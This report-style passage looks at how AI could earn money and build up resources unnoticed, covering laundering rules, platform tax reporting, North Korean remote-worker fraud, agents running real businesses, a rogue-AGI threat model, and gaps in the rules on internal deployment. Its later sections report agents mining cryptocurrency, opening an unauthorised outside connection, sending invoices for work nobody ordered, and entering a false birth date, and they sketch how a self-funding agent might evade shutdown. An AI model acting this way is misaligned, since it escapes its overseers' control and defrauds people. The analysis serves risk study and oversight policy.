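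Price-tracking websites valued all *Counter-Strike* skins at about $6 billion in October 2025. Valve then gave players a new way to obtain rare knives and gloves, and the estimated total fell by nearly $2 billion within days. These valuations multiply recent prices by the number of items, so owners could not have sold everything for that much. Even so, in a market with no financial supervisor, one company's change to a game altered the wealth of many people who had treated skins as an investment.

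Valve's records are in some ways better than a bank's because they can show each transfer of an item between accounts, but they don't show what a buyer paid on an outside website. The website has a record of the price, and the seller's bank has a record of the payment from the website, but no authority routinely combines the three sets of records. US money-laundering rules can apply to businesses that exchange virtual currency for dollars, but it is less clear how far they cover a site that sells decorated virtual weapons.

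### Art and football

Art dealers handle far fewer transactions than streaming services or game markets, but a single sale can be worth millions of dollars. In *The Art Industry and U.S. Policies That Undermine Sanctions* (2020), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined what dealers know about their customers. It traced purchases connected to Arkady and Boris Rotenberg, Russian businessmen whom the US sanctioned in March 2014. Companies that investigators linked to the brothers then bought more than $18 million of art in the United States, including a Magritte painting for $7.5 million.

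Sanctions barred art dealers and auction houses from doing business with the Rotenbergs, but the law did not require them to run the customer checks that banks must. The large auction houses had voluntary policies against money laundering, but they treated the adviser who bid for a painting as the buyer, without establishing who was supplying the money. The payments also passed through banks, which were legally required to check their customers but did not stop the payments. The investigation is strong evidence of how a hidden owner can use an agent, but it covered only one network and so can't show how common the practice is.

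A 2018 EU directive extended anti-money-laundering rules to the art trade, and member states had to apply it by January 2020. It covers dealers and intermediaries in art sales worth at least €10,000. They must identify the customer and the beneficial owner, and file a suspicious activity report when a sale looks criminal. The UK introduced similar duties in January 2020, with its tax authority as the supervisor.

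The United States has moved more slowly. Congress extended its main money-laundering law to antiquities dealers at the start of 2021, but the duties depend on rules that the Treasury had not issued by mid-2025. The Treasury studied the wider art market in 2022 and found some evidence of money laundering involving expensive works, but recommended dealing with other sectors, such as property, first. In July 2025 senators introduced a bill that would extend the law to art dealers and auction houses.

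A regulation the EU adopted in 2024 will extend money-laundering rules to professional football clubs and football agents from July 2029. Clubs pay large sums, often through agents, for players whose value is hard to judge, and new owners can put in money whose source is unclear. Clubs will have to check player transfers and their dealings with investors, sponsors and agents. Member states may exempt some smaller clubs if the risk is low. England's Football Governance Act 2025 instead created a regulator that licenses clubs and examines whether their owners are suitable.

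In art and football, legislators could identify a limited group of businesses and a type of large payment worth checking. A €10,000 threshold would never catch streaming fraud if it applied to individual plays, but if it applied to payouts it might have caught Smith, who reported earning about $110,000 a month by June 2019. The rules for art and football, however, are about who is paying and where the money came from. A dealer must find out who owns the company that buys a painting, but doesn't need to ask whether an AI agent chose the painting or earned the money to pay for it.

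### What private monitoring replaces

Platforms do some of the work that a public authority does in finance. Their automated checks on plays and trades are a form of transaction surveillance, often faster than a regulator could run. Distributors that verify customers' identities before accepting their music do part of a licensing authority's job. Streaming services can withhold money within days, while prosecutors took more than six years from the distributor's first warning to charge Smith.

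However, a platform can only act within its own business. It can remove an account but can't demand bank records to find out who else the owner works with, and it doesn't know whether someone it has banned is earning money from game items instead. It also sets its own rules and can tighten or relax its checks when its commercial interests change. An honest musician whose songs attract automated plays from a stranger may lose royalties with little explanation.

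Most importantly for public oversight, the platform can usually keep what it finds to itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens life or safety. That rule does not require a company to report fake plays, even if it discovers a billion of them.

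## What goes unseen in informal services and remote work?

A street vendor, or a cleaner who takes cash, may leave no record with anyone. They work in the informal economy, meaning paid work and trade that is legal in itself but that nobody registers, taxes or inspects. More than half of the world's workers have informal jobs. AI can do little of this work without people, but it can do much of the coding, writing, design and tutoring that people sell online. Online work usually leaves records with a platform, an employer or a bank, but these mostly consist of a name and a sum of money, so they may not show who did the work. North Korea, for example, has spent years getting its programmers hired under other people's names.

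### Who works informally

The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, expects about 2.1 billion people to work informally in 2026 (Lennon, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, 2026). Informal work made up 57.9 per cent of all employment in 2025, slightly more than in 2015 (UN Statistics Division, *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, 2026). The share fell gradually between 2005 and 2019, but the decline has stalled.

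The share of workers with informal jobs varies widely by region. It is about 88 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, 54 per cent in eastern and south-eastern Asia, 51 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 8 per cent in Europe and northern America, and 1.4 per cent in Australia and New Zealand.

About a third of informal jobs are in agriculture, and many of the rest are in trade, manufacturing and construction, according to People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, a summary of an ILO analysis. Some informal jobs are in registered companies. A waiter whose restaurant has a licence and files accounts still has an informal job if the owner pays him in cash and makes no social security contributions. A government can therefore have detailed records on a business but no record of some of its workers.

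### How statisticians count unrecorded work

The ILO's figures come from national statistical offices, which interview a sample of households about their jobs, including whether labour law and social security cover them in practice. People have less reason to hide a job from a statistician than from a tax inspector, because statistical offices keep individual answers confidential.

The ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) classifies a business as informal if it sells at least some of what it produces, has no legal existence or full accounts separate from its owner's, and either is unregistered, has unregistered workers or is smaller than a limit set by the country. People who run such a business have informal jobs. So do family members who help out in any business, and employees whom labour law, income tax or social protection does not cover.

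When the ILO described this method in 2023, it had at least one year of survey data for three-quarters of the countries it wanted to cover. It estimated the missing figures with statistical models that relate informality to characteristics such as income per person and the share of people living in cities. A poor, mostly rural country with no survey would get a high estimate because similar countries have high rates. The world total is therefore partly a prediction, though probably a good one because informality is so stable.

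The method is much less suited to finding AI-run businesses. It classifies people only by their main job, so a nurse who sells AI-written advertising copy in the evenings, without declaring it, counts as a formal worker. And because it counts people, an unregistered business in which one person used AI agents to do the work of fifty would add at most one to its count of informal workers.

Other economists instead estimate how much money is hidden. *Do Different Estimation Methods Lead to Implausible Differences* compares six approaches. In one, economists look for households that spend more than their reported income would explain. Suppose a self-employed plumber reports an income of €30,000 but buys as much food as employees who earn €36,000. If the households are otherwise alike, the plumber may be hiding about €6,000. In another approach, economists assume that people use cash for hidden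 trade and look for more cash in circulation than incomes, taxes and interest rates would explain.

The best-known method for estimating the size of the hidden economy is MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes). It infers the size from high taxes and heavy regulation, which should increase it, and from changes in cash use and official employment, which should reflect it. The model yields only relative sizes, so economists scale the results using an estimate from another method. Critics argue that published MIMIC figures are conceptually flawed and that other researchers can't reproduce them from the documentation.

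An AI business that took electronic payments and reinvested its profits would add nothing to cash in circulation and little to its owner's grocery bill. Methods that estimate informal income from household spending or cash in circulation could therefore miss it, even if they measured the earnings of plumbers and market traders perfectly.

### Cash work and online work

AI can help a cleaner answer messages, set prices and plan a route between houses, but a person still has to do the cleaning. The same is true of cooking, building, childcare and most farm work. The owner of an informal cleaning business could use AI to run the office, but would have to recruit more cleaners to grow much, and a business with hundreds of workers is hard to hide. The 2.1 billion figure therefore greatly overstates how much of the economy AI could earn money in unwatched.

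Small online jobs are different because an AI system can do the whole task. A client who wants a logo, a translation or a piece of code sends instructions and receives a file, and may never speak to whoever made it. Tutoring by text is similar, although a pupil who expects a video call is harder to satisfy.

A designer who finishes three logos a day at $50 each, 250 days a year, earns $37,500. An AI agent that finished 60 a day at the same price would earn $750,000, but it would need twenty times as many clients, and those clients can use AI too. When a logo costs almost nothing to produce, competition will soon push its price below $50, so income from this kind of work could be large only for a while.

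Online jobs are also easier to trace than cash jobs. The client usually finds the freelancer through a platform and pays electronically, and a bank or payment firm has had to identify the owner of the account that receives the money. The part of this economy where AI is most useful is therefore also the part that leaves the most records.

### What platforms tell tax offices

The EU's main rules on platform reporting, known as DAC7, amend its directive on administrative cooperation in tax and have applied since 2023. According to *DAC7 for sellers*, a guide from the Dutch tax authority, platforms must collect, verify and report data about people who sell goods or personal services, or who rent out property or vehicles. The report includes the seller's address, tax number, earnings in each quarter and number of jobs or sales. Platforms send it by the end of January for the previous year, and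 tax offices pass the data to the seller's home country within the EU.

Platforms don't have to report small sellers of goods who make fewer than 30 sales a year worth no more than €2,000 in total. Personal services have no such minimum, so a platform must report a student who earns €100 from one translation.

The United States sets a much higher threshold for its equivalent, Form 1099-K. A platform has to file the form only if a seller receives more than $20,000 and has more than 200 transactions, according to the US tax agency, the IRS (2025). Congress voted in 2021 to lower the threshold to $600 a year but reversed the change in 2025, before the lower limit had taken full effect.

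Both conditions must apply, so the federal rule is more likely to cover many small jobs than a few large ones. A freelance programmer who completes 40 jobs at $2,000 each earns $80,000 without triggering a federal form, while one who completes 250 jobs at $100 each earns $25,000 and does trigger it. Some states have lower thresholds, and a platform can file anyway.

A US business that pays a freelancer directly files a different form, the 1099-NEC. Cole (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Changes 1099 Thresholds*, reports that the same 2025 law raised the form's threshold to $2,000. Businesses generally don't have to file it for payments to corporations, and private customers don't have to file it at all. The income is still taxable, and the IRS's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill* reminds gig workers to declare all of it, whether or not they receive a form. When no form is filed, the agency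 has to rely more on the worker's honesty.

Neither the European report nor the American forms include a question about whether AI did the work. DAC7 may even exclude some AI work, because it defines a personal service as work "performed by one or more individuals" at a user's request, according to International Tax Review's *DAC7 adds reporting obligations for EU digital platform operators*. A lawyer could argue that a translation produced entirely by an AI agent doesn't meet that definition. The platform would probably report the payment anyway, because it wouldn't know that an AI had done the translation.

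DAC7 has a clearer gap for digital products. It defines goods as tangible property, and a ready-made download is not a service performed at someone's request. An author who sells AI-written e-books through a platform therefore generally falls outside all four categories, though someone who sells used paperbacks there may be covered.

The job counts could still help a tax office notice unusual uses of AI. A seller who completed 5,000 translations in a quarter would have averaged about 55 a day, including weekends. One person could not do that unaided, although an agency with many translators could. But tax offices collect the figures to check whether people have declared their income, so they have little reason to look further at a seller who has declared everything.

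The European Commission acknowledges in its *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) that officials still have trouble identifying taxpayers and automatically matching the data exchanged under the wider directive to national databases, so they have to do some of this work by hand. The proposal, published in June, would introduce a tool for verifying tax numbers. It would also exclude some small and medium-sized platforms from DAC7, partly because businesses complained about large volumes of reports that revealed no tax risk, according to KPMG's *European Commission issues DAC recast proposal* (2026). The exclusion would reduce this burden but leave more online sellers unreported.

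There is little evidence yet of how much undeclared income DAC7 has uncovered. The European Commission's latest evaluation of the directive includes only qualitative information on this, because tax offices first exchanged the relevant data in February 2024.

### Payroll and identity checks

Tax offices learn more about employees than about freelancers. An employer withholds tax from each paycheck and reports the worker's name, tax number and wages. In the United States, employers must also check documents that establish a new employee's identity and right to work, but they don't have to do this for independent contractors.

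These checks are made at hiring and cover the person's name and legal status. They don't show the authorities who does the work afterwards. If a remote employee gives every task to an AI agent, the payroll record looks the same as that of a colleague who works unaided. The employer may notice from the quality or speed of the work, but has no general duty to tell anyone.

US employers report each worker's wages to a state agency every quarter, mainly so that the state can administer unemployment insurance. If a person used AI to hold five full-time remote jobs, these records could reveal what a single employer would miss, because all five employers would report wages for the same person. Holding several jobs at once may breach an employment contract but is not normally a crime, and the agencies do not collect the data to look for it.

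### North Korea's remote workers

The North Korean government has sent computer programmers abroad for years, mainly to China and Russia, and had them work for foreign companies under false identities. International sanctions largely prevent them from doing this work under their own names. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, the government takes most of the wages and uses them to support its weapons programmes.

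A UN panel of experts reported in 2024 that the workers brought in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. The US Treasury said in March 2026 that the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. It did not explain its method or separate wages from money that some workers extort from their employers. The higher number may reflect growth, a different definition or better intelligence, so the two estimates do not establish a trend.

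AI tools have made it easier for the workers to get hired and keep their jobs. In July 2024 the US security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. He had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and had passed a background check and four video interviews. The company's security software raised an alert soon after he received his work laptop.

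Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to prepare job applications, pass technical tests and do the work once hired. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. Anthropic concluded that the North Korean government no longer needed to spend years training each worker. The company could observe only how people used its own model, but its evidence suggests that AI can do enough of a programmer's job to satisfy an employer for some time.

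### Three prosecutions

On 15 April 2026 the US government announced prison sentences for Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans who had helped a group of these workers since about 2021. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how the group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, many among the 500 largest in the country. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two smaller cases that ended in May.

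| Defendants | Prison sentence | Companies deceived | Earnings from the companies | Payments to US helpers | Companies' losses and clean-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 108 and 92 months | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared by six people | At least $3 million |
| Erick Prince | 18 months | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 to Prince | More than $1 million |
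| Matthew Knoot | 18 months | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | More than $500,000 |

The figures for companies and earnings in Prince's row cover a wider group of defendants, one of whom was still awaiting trial in May. An earlier case was larger than any of these. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping workers who earned more than $17 million from over 300 companies.

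The workers relied heavily on helpers in the United States. Employers sent laptops to what they thought were their new employees' homes, where the helpers received them and let the workers abroad use them. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together kept hundreds of computers. The two Wangs also set up companies with no real business and opened accounts for them, and millions of dollars in wages passed through those accounts. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme.

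The six Americans received about 14 per cent of the revenue. Even with their help, revenue averaged only about $50,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short or modestly paid. The harm went beyond the wages, because one worker also obtained files, including export-controlled technical data, from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

### How investigators found them

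When the Justice Department announced the sentences, it did not say what first exposed the Wangs. By October 2024 investigators knew enough to search eight places in three states, where they recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices. They also took over the websites of the group's front companies. In Knoot's case, the scheme ended when the FBI searched his Nashville home in August 2023.

Most of the money had gone by then. In June 2025 the government announced that it had seized 29 accounts used to launder workers' earnings, but the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars. The court ordered the Wangs to forfeit the $600,000 they had received for helping, and the government had collected $400,000 of it by the time of the announcement. Eight other people charged in the case were still at large.

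Payroll reporting did not expose Knoot's scheme, although his employers seem to have filed the required records. Most or all of the wages were reported to the tax and social security systems under the name of "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen. An official who looked him up would have found a taxpayer with a plausible job. The real Andrew could have discovered the fraud if the tax agency had asked him about wages he never earned, but that would have taken months and required him to complain.

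Each of the hundred companies also saw only the one or few suspicious employees it had hired, while the addresses and accounts that connected them were spread across delivery firms, banks and tax agencies. The banks that dealt with Archegos and the distributors that dealt with Michael Smith had the same difficulty. But employers have less reason than banks to investigate, because a programmer who does acceptable work is not an obvious problem.

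### How much depended on a state

The cases are good evidence that someone can work for large American companies for years under a false name, but not of how often this happens, since they include only schemes that investigators found. The earnings in the three prosecutions from 2026 total a little over $6 million across several years, less than 1 per cent of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone.

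The scheme probably needed a state behind it to reach this scale. US agencies say that individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year. Even if all of them earned that much, it would take nearly 2,700 workers to bring in $800 million. North Korea can select and train people, send them abroad and take their pay, which no ordinary criminal group could do with so many programmers. State companies manage the teams, and the government can shelter people charged by foreign prosecutors. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* describes sanctions on North Korean bankers who laundered the proceeds. The Treasury has also sanctioned a businessman in Vietnam who converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years.

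Other parts of the operation didn't need a state's help. Ordinary criminals also steal identities and set up front companies, and Knoot helped for $15,100. If Anthropic is right that people with few technical skills can now hold these jobs, AI has weakened the state's advantage in training. A private group could probably run the same scheme with a few dozen jobs, although it would lack a safe country to work from and would have to find its own way to move the money.

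North Korea also needed to deceive employers because sanctions shut its workers out. An American company that sells programming done by its AI agents under its own name and declares the income doesn't need to deceive its customers, and neither does a lawful seller of AI music. Such a company would show none of the warning signs that led to the prosecutions. The tax office would see a small company with high revenue and hardly any wages, which also describes a successful consultant's company.

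## Could advanced AI be used to build up resources unnoticed?

Building up resources unnoticed takes five steps: earning money with AI, doing so in a sector with little oversight, growing large, staying unnoticed while growing, and turning the money into compute, property or influence. Any of these steps can fail, and if each independently had a 50 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. In practice the steps affect one another. An owner who grows larger is harder to overlook, but can also afford staff and lawyers who make the last step easier.

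"Unnoticed" can mean that no authority knows the money exists, or that authorities know about the money but not that AI earned it. Hiding the money is usually illegal, because income is taxable. Hiding the AI's role takes no effort, because tax returns have no question about AI use.

Four kinds of actor might try this, and they run into trouble at different steps:

| Step | Criminals | States | Companies | AI systems acting without authorisation |
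|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money with AI | Proven, in fraud | Proven | Proven | Lost money in recent tests |
| Using a thinly watched sector | Proven | Proven | Lawful, but often less profitable | Possible with access to accounts |
| Growing large | Millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions | Billions | No known case |
| Staying unnoticed | For years, despite early suspicion | For years, in part | Income visible, use of AI mostly not | One agent caught during training |
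| Turning money into resources | Possible on a modest scale | Easy at home, harder under sanctions | Routine | Possible with cryptocurrency or human help |

### Earning money with AI

People already make money with AI in poorly watched businesses. Michael Smith collected royalties on AI-generated songs, and North Korea's programmers use AI to get and keep remote jobs. In both cases, people designed the scheme and handled the accounts. An AI system acting without authorisation would have to manage the whole business, and tests with real money suggest this is still difficult.

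In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each devised and ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test began on 30 November 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. Together the businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, mostly of energy-code reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, but it spent heavily on advertising. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales and lost the least money because it was the least active.

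Few businesses run by people make a profit in their first three days either, and the rules banned unsolicited messages, so the test is weak evidence about what an agent could earn in a year. Simulations can cover longer periods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models manage a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Real customers and suppliers are less predictable than simulated ones, and the gap between the two results suggests that the difference matters a lot.

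Freelance work is probably a better guide, because it needs no shop and little advertising. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and human judges compare their work with a paid professional's. When the index was first released, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than a year later.

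Whether that is enough to live on depends on costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition for an AI agent that pays its own way as:

expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud servers + payment fees + failed attempts

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an agent spent the full $150 on every project and produced acceptable work 15.8 per cent of the time, each accepted project would cost it about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158). It would lose money if its jobs paid less than that on average. An agent that could predict which jobs it was good at would do much better, since current models finish some coding and digital art jobs in minutes.

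Employers expect more than clients who hire for a single project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A criminal or a company using these models can check the output and discard the failures, but an agent working alone has to notice its own failures.

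### Doing it in a thinly watched sector

Anyone can start a business that needs no licence. Even without a regulator, though, the business still needs intermediaries to handle its payments, host it or list it, and those firms have their own limits.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of other people's software. After an email company blocked its account, Qwen sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. xAI's Grok 4.5 sent job seekers so many messages that one complained on a public forum.

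No regulator was involved. Email companies enforced their sending limits, recipients complained, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the two agents. The invoices had gone out through a large payment company, but the researchers, not the company, cancelled them. Spam is also unusually easy to notice, whereas a business that sells decent work to willing customers gives them no reason to complain.

Identity checks are another obstacle, though they vary in strength. A sign-up form that accepts any plausible birth date mainly stops applicants who are unwilling to lie. In Andon Labs' test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented birth date on such a form, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

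Physical businesses leave more traces, even in sectors with almost no rules on AI. In April 2026, Andon Labs put a Gemini agent in charge of a Stockholm café. The agent set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. By mid-May it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The city, the wholesalers and the baristas knew about the café. An unauthorised agent would have needed a person or company to deal with most of them on its behalf.

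An established company usually gives up income when it moves to another sector, as a trading firm would if it switched to making games. The developer of a general-purpose model has less to lose, since the same model can trade, write games and produce advertising.

### How quickly a small actor could catch up

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) is a short post by the AI researcher Mark Xu, based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Xu and Shulman consider an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control and then competes with the developer. They begin with the reason to doubt this scenario, which is that the developer would have far more money.

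Their comparison is an employee with $100 million who leaves a hedge fund worth $1 trillion. The fund is 10,000 times richer. Even if the employee's wealth doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take about 13 years:

2¹³ = 8,192 and 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so the gap closes after about 13.3 years

The same calculation works for any pair of growth rates:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln[(1 + small actor's growth) ÷ (1 + rival's growth)]

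If the fund grows by 5 per cent a year, the employee's resources have to grow by 110 per cent to double the ratio in one year (1.05 × 2 = 2.10). The table gives the number of years needed at slower growth rates and for other gaps, again with a rival that grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Small actor's yearly growth | Rival 100 times larger | Rival 10,000 times larger | Rival 1,000,000 times larger |
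|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 198 | 297 |
| 50% | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| 110% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Xu and Shulman described the employee's advantage as a "2x higher yearly growth rate", which could also mean growth of 10 per cent a year against 5. A commenter called Hoagy pointed this out and estimated that it would then take 189 years; the exact answer is 198. Hardly any investor has sustained returns of 110 per cent a year for a decade, so the 13-year figure assumes remarkable success.

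However, an actor can become important long before it matches a trillion-dollar rival. An actor that starts with $100,000 and doubles it every year has about $102 million after ten years. Half of that arrives in the tenth year, so most of the money passes through banks when the actor is already large.

Growth also tends to slow as a business fills its market. Smith drew on a limited pool of royalties, and cheap AI labour pushes down the price of whatever it produces. Outside money could speed growth up again. Hoagy pointed out that the investment company BlackRock reached its size largely by attracting other people's capital, which can arrive much faster than profits accumulate. But an owner who raises money from investors has to tell them something about the business.

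### What a copied model is worth

Xu and Shulman respond to the 13-year calculation by arguing that money is the wrong measure of what the employee took. A hedge fund's value lies partly in its trading strategies, so an employee who knows them may carry closer to 10 per cent of the fund's value than 0.01 per cent. An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model, and a copy of the model contains all of that asset.

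Xu and Shulman illustrate this with an invented example. A developer, Alpha, spends $1 trillion to train a model. A monopoly on such models is worth one to three times the training cost, but competition from a second company, Beta, would halve the total profit. Beta expects to win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. At the low end, the model is worth $1 trillion × ½ × 10 per cent, or $50 billion, to Beta. At the high end, it is worth $3 trillion × ½ × 50 per cent, or $750 billion, although Xu and Shulman put it at $1.5 trillion. Either way, the copy starts with an asset worth far more than it could quickly earn.

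The calculation depends heavily on its assumption about competition. Ben Pace, who works on the forum where the post appeared, objected that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until hardly any profit remains. Xu replied that he was unsure what would happen, since software costs very little to copy. The copied model would also lose much of its value if several developers had similar models, or if one published a comparable model for anyone to download.

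Other commenters thought the comparison of resources was misleading. Donald Hobson argued that companies can lose control of money through theft or sabotage, and that one decisive invention might matter more than wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo compared the copied AI to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who defeated much larger opponents. These are reasons to think a small actor could win a conflict, but they don't address whether it could grow quietly.

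A sale would also be hard to keep secret, because Beta would have to explain where its new model came from and Alpha would have good reason to investigate. If the copy instead stayed hidden and earned money by working, the compute it could rent and the customers it could find would limit its value. Xu and Shulman's argument therefore makes rapid growth more plausible, but mostly growth that others would notice.

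### AI agents that pay their own costs

Researchers discussed self-sustaining AI agents well before any could run a shop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined a set of abilities called autonomous replication and adaptation, which included making money "through freelance work or cybercrime". The concern was that copies of a model could spend their earnings on more copies.

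In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated what such agents might earn from business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account. METR calculated that 5 per cent of the market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Victims reported about $2.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2023. Five per cent of that is about $145 million, so METR's figure must include losses not reported to the FBI.

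The estimate assumed that agents could win this share of the fraud, collect the proceeds and spend them on compute. The first assumption is the hardest to test. The agents that Bottleneck Labs ran sent bulk sales emails rather than messages tailored to one victim, so their failure is weak evidence about whether agents could succeed at fraud. But agents entering the market would have to compete with human criminals who now have the same AI tools, and victims are more wary than before.

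Collecting the money is harder for an agent than for a person. Companies usually pay suppliers by bank transfer, and Qu and colleagues note that because agents have no legal identity, they have trouble using ordinary banks. An agent would need human accomplices or an account in someone else's name. A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a digital key, but few victims of this fraud expect to pay an invoice in cryptocurrency.

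The assumption about spending has become more realistic. Some AI services and cloud providers accept cryptocurrency, and payment companies are building systems that let software pay for what it uses. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that an honest seller of compute may not know its customer is an AI system.

Qu and colleagues add that agents are hard to shut down only if they start new copies faster than others remove them. If providers close ten copies a week and the agent can pay for only eight new ones, the number of copies falls, however clever each one is. The researchers call such agents a near-term possibility but find little evidence that any can support themselves for long. The incomes they cite are small. One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

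An agent has taken resources without permission in at least one documented case. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent called ROME, which a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for succeeding at practice tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder.

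Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that an AI agent had used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the research team's control. Neither action was part of its task. The researchers, who kept getting alerts at irregular intervals, compared the times with their training logs and found that the traffic behind the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They tightened its restrictions and changed the training.

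The researchers describe the mining as a side effect of training, so the case is poor evidence that the agent was trying to build up wealth. It is more useful for judging whether such activity would be detected. The first warning came from the cloud provider's security system, and the team initially misread it. Mining produces recognisable network traffic, so an agent that used the same chips to write advertising copy might not have triggered an alert.

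The leading developers run many agents inside their own systems, where an unauthorised agent could access more computing power. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents at four such companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

### When a developer keeps its best model for itself

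The developer of an advanced model can earn money, hire people and rent compute without deceiving anyone. It may also have stronger models than its customers. A developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, including unreleased ones, is called internal deployment. A developer could use an unreleased model to trade shares, invent materials or compete with its customers in software, and few outsiders would know which model it had used.

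Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development, because the system is already doing useful work. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones. They may also have powers that customers never get, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs. The paper compares how four sets of rules treated this kind of use as of January 2026:

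| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer report or reassess? | What can the authority learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, with an exemption for systems built only for scientific research | When the model changes materially, as the developer judges it | General safety procedures and serious incidents; detailed reports on models placed on the market |
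| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it does not define "extensive" use | Every quarter | Summaries of risk assessments; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Every quarter | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| US federal bill on AI risk evaluation | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release | Before release | Code, data and models on request |

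Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules, one of which is ambiguous scope. A company may test a model, use it to write code and improve it with the results in the same week, which makes it unclear when research ends and regulated use begins. The EU's rules depend on a chain of definitions that nobody had tested, and the American state laws leave the developer to decide what counts as extensive use.

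Assessing a model only at fixed times leaves another gap, because the model can change between assessments. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it on company data and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable. If the company considered each change minor, it may not have had to disclose any of them. The quarterly report that eventually follows contains a summary rather than the test results.

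The third gap is a lack of independent information. When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and journalists can examine it, but an internal model gets no such scrutiny. This can leave an authority unable to act, because it needs to know what a company has built to establish that the law applies, but cannot demand that information until it has established this. New York's register lists the companies officials can ask, but not the systems those companies run.

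The state laws also mainly address catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a model. A quarterly summary could therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning that the model had earned $2 billion from trading. If the developer bought shares in Europe, trade reports could record that an algorithm made the decision, but there would be no comparable record if it published games under several brands.

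Several things would still limit a developer. Its own trading would have to earn more than customers would pay for the same compute. Customers might leave a supplier that uses better models to compete with them. Many employees would know about it, and California's law protects some of them if they report safety concerns. Investors and auditors would see the income in the accounts, even if it was labelled "software" or "investments".

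ARI reported that the US government has blocked some model releases. A developer that can't sell access to a blocked model could have more reason to use it for its own business, unless the government restricts that too.

### Does size give the owner away?

The best reason to doubt that anyone could grow large unnoticed is that large sums are hard to hide from other organizations. Banks compare payments with a customer's history, tax offices receive returns, and cloud providers know how much computing power each customer rents. A business that doubles in size every year looks unusual to all three.

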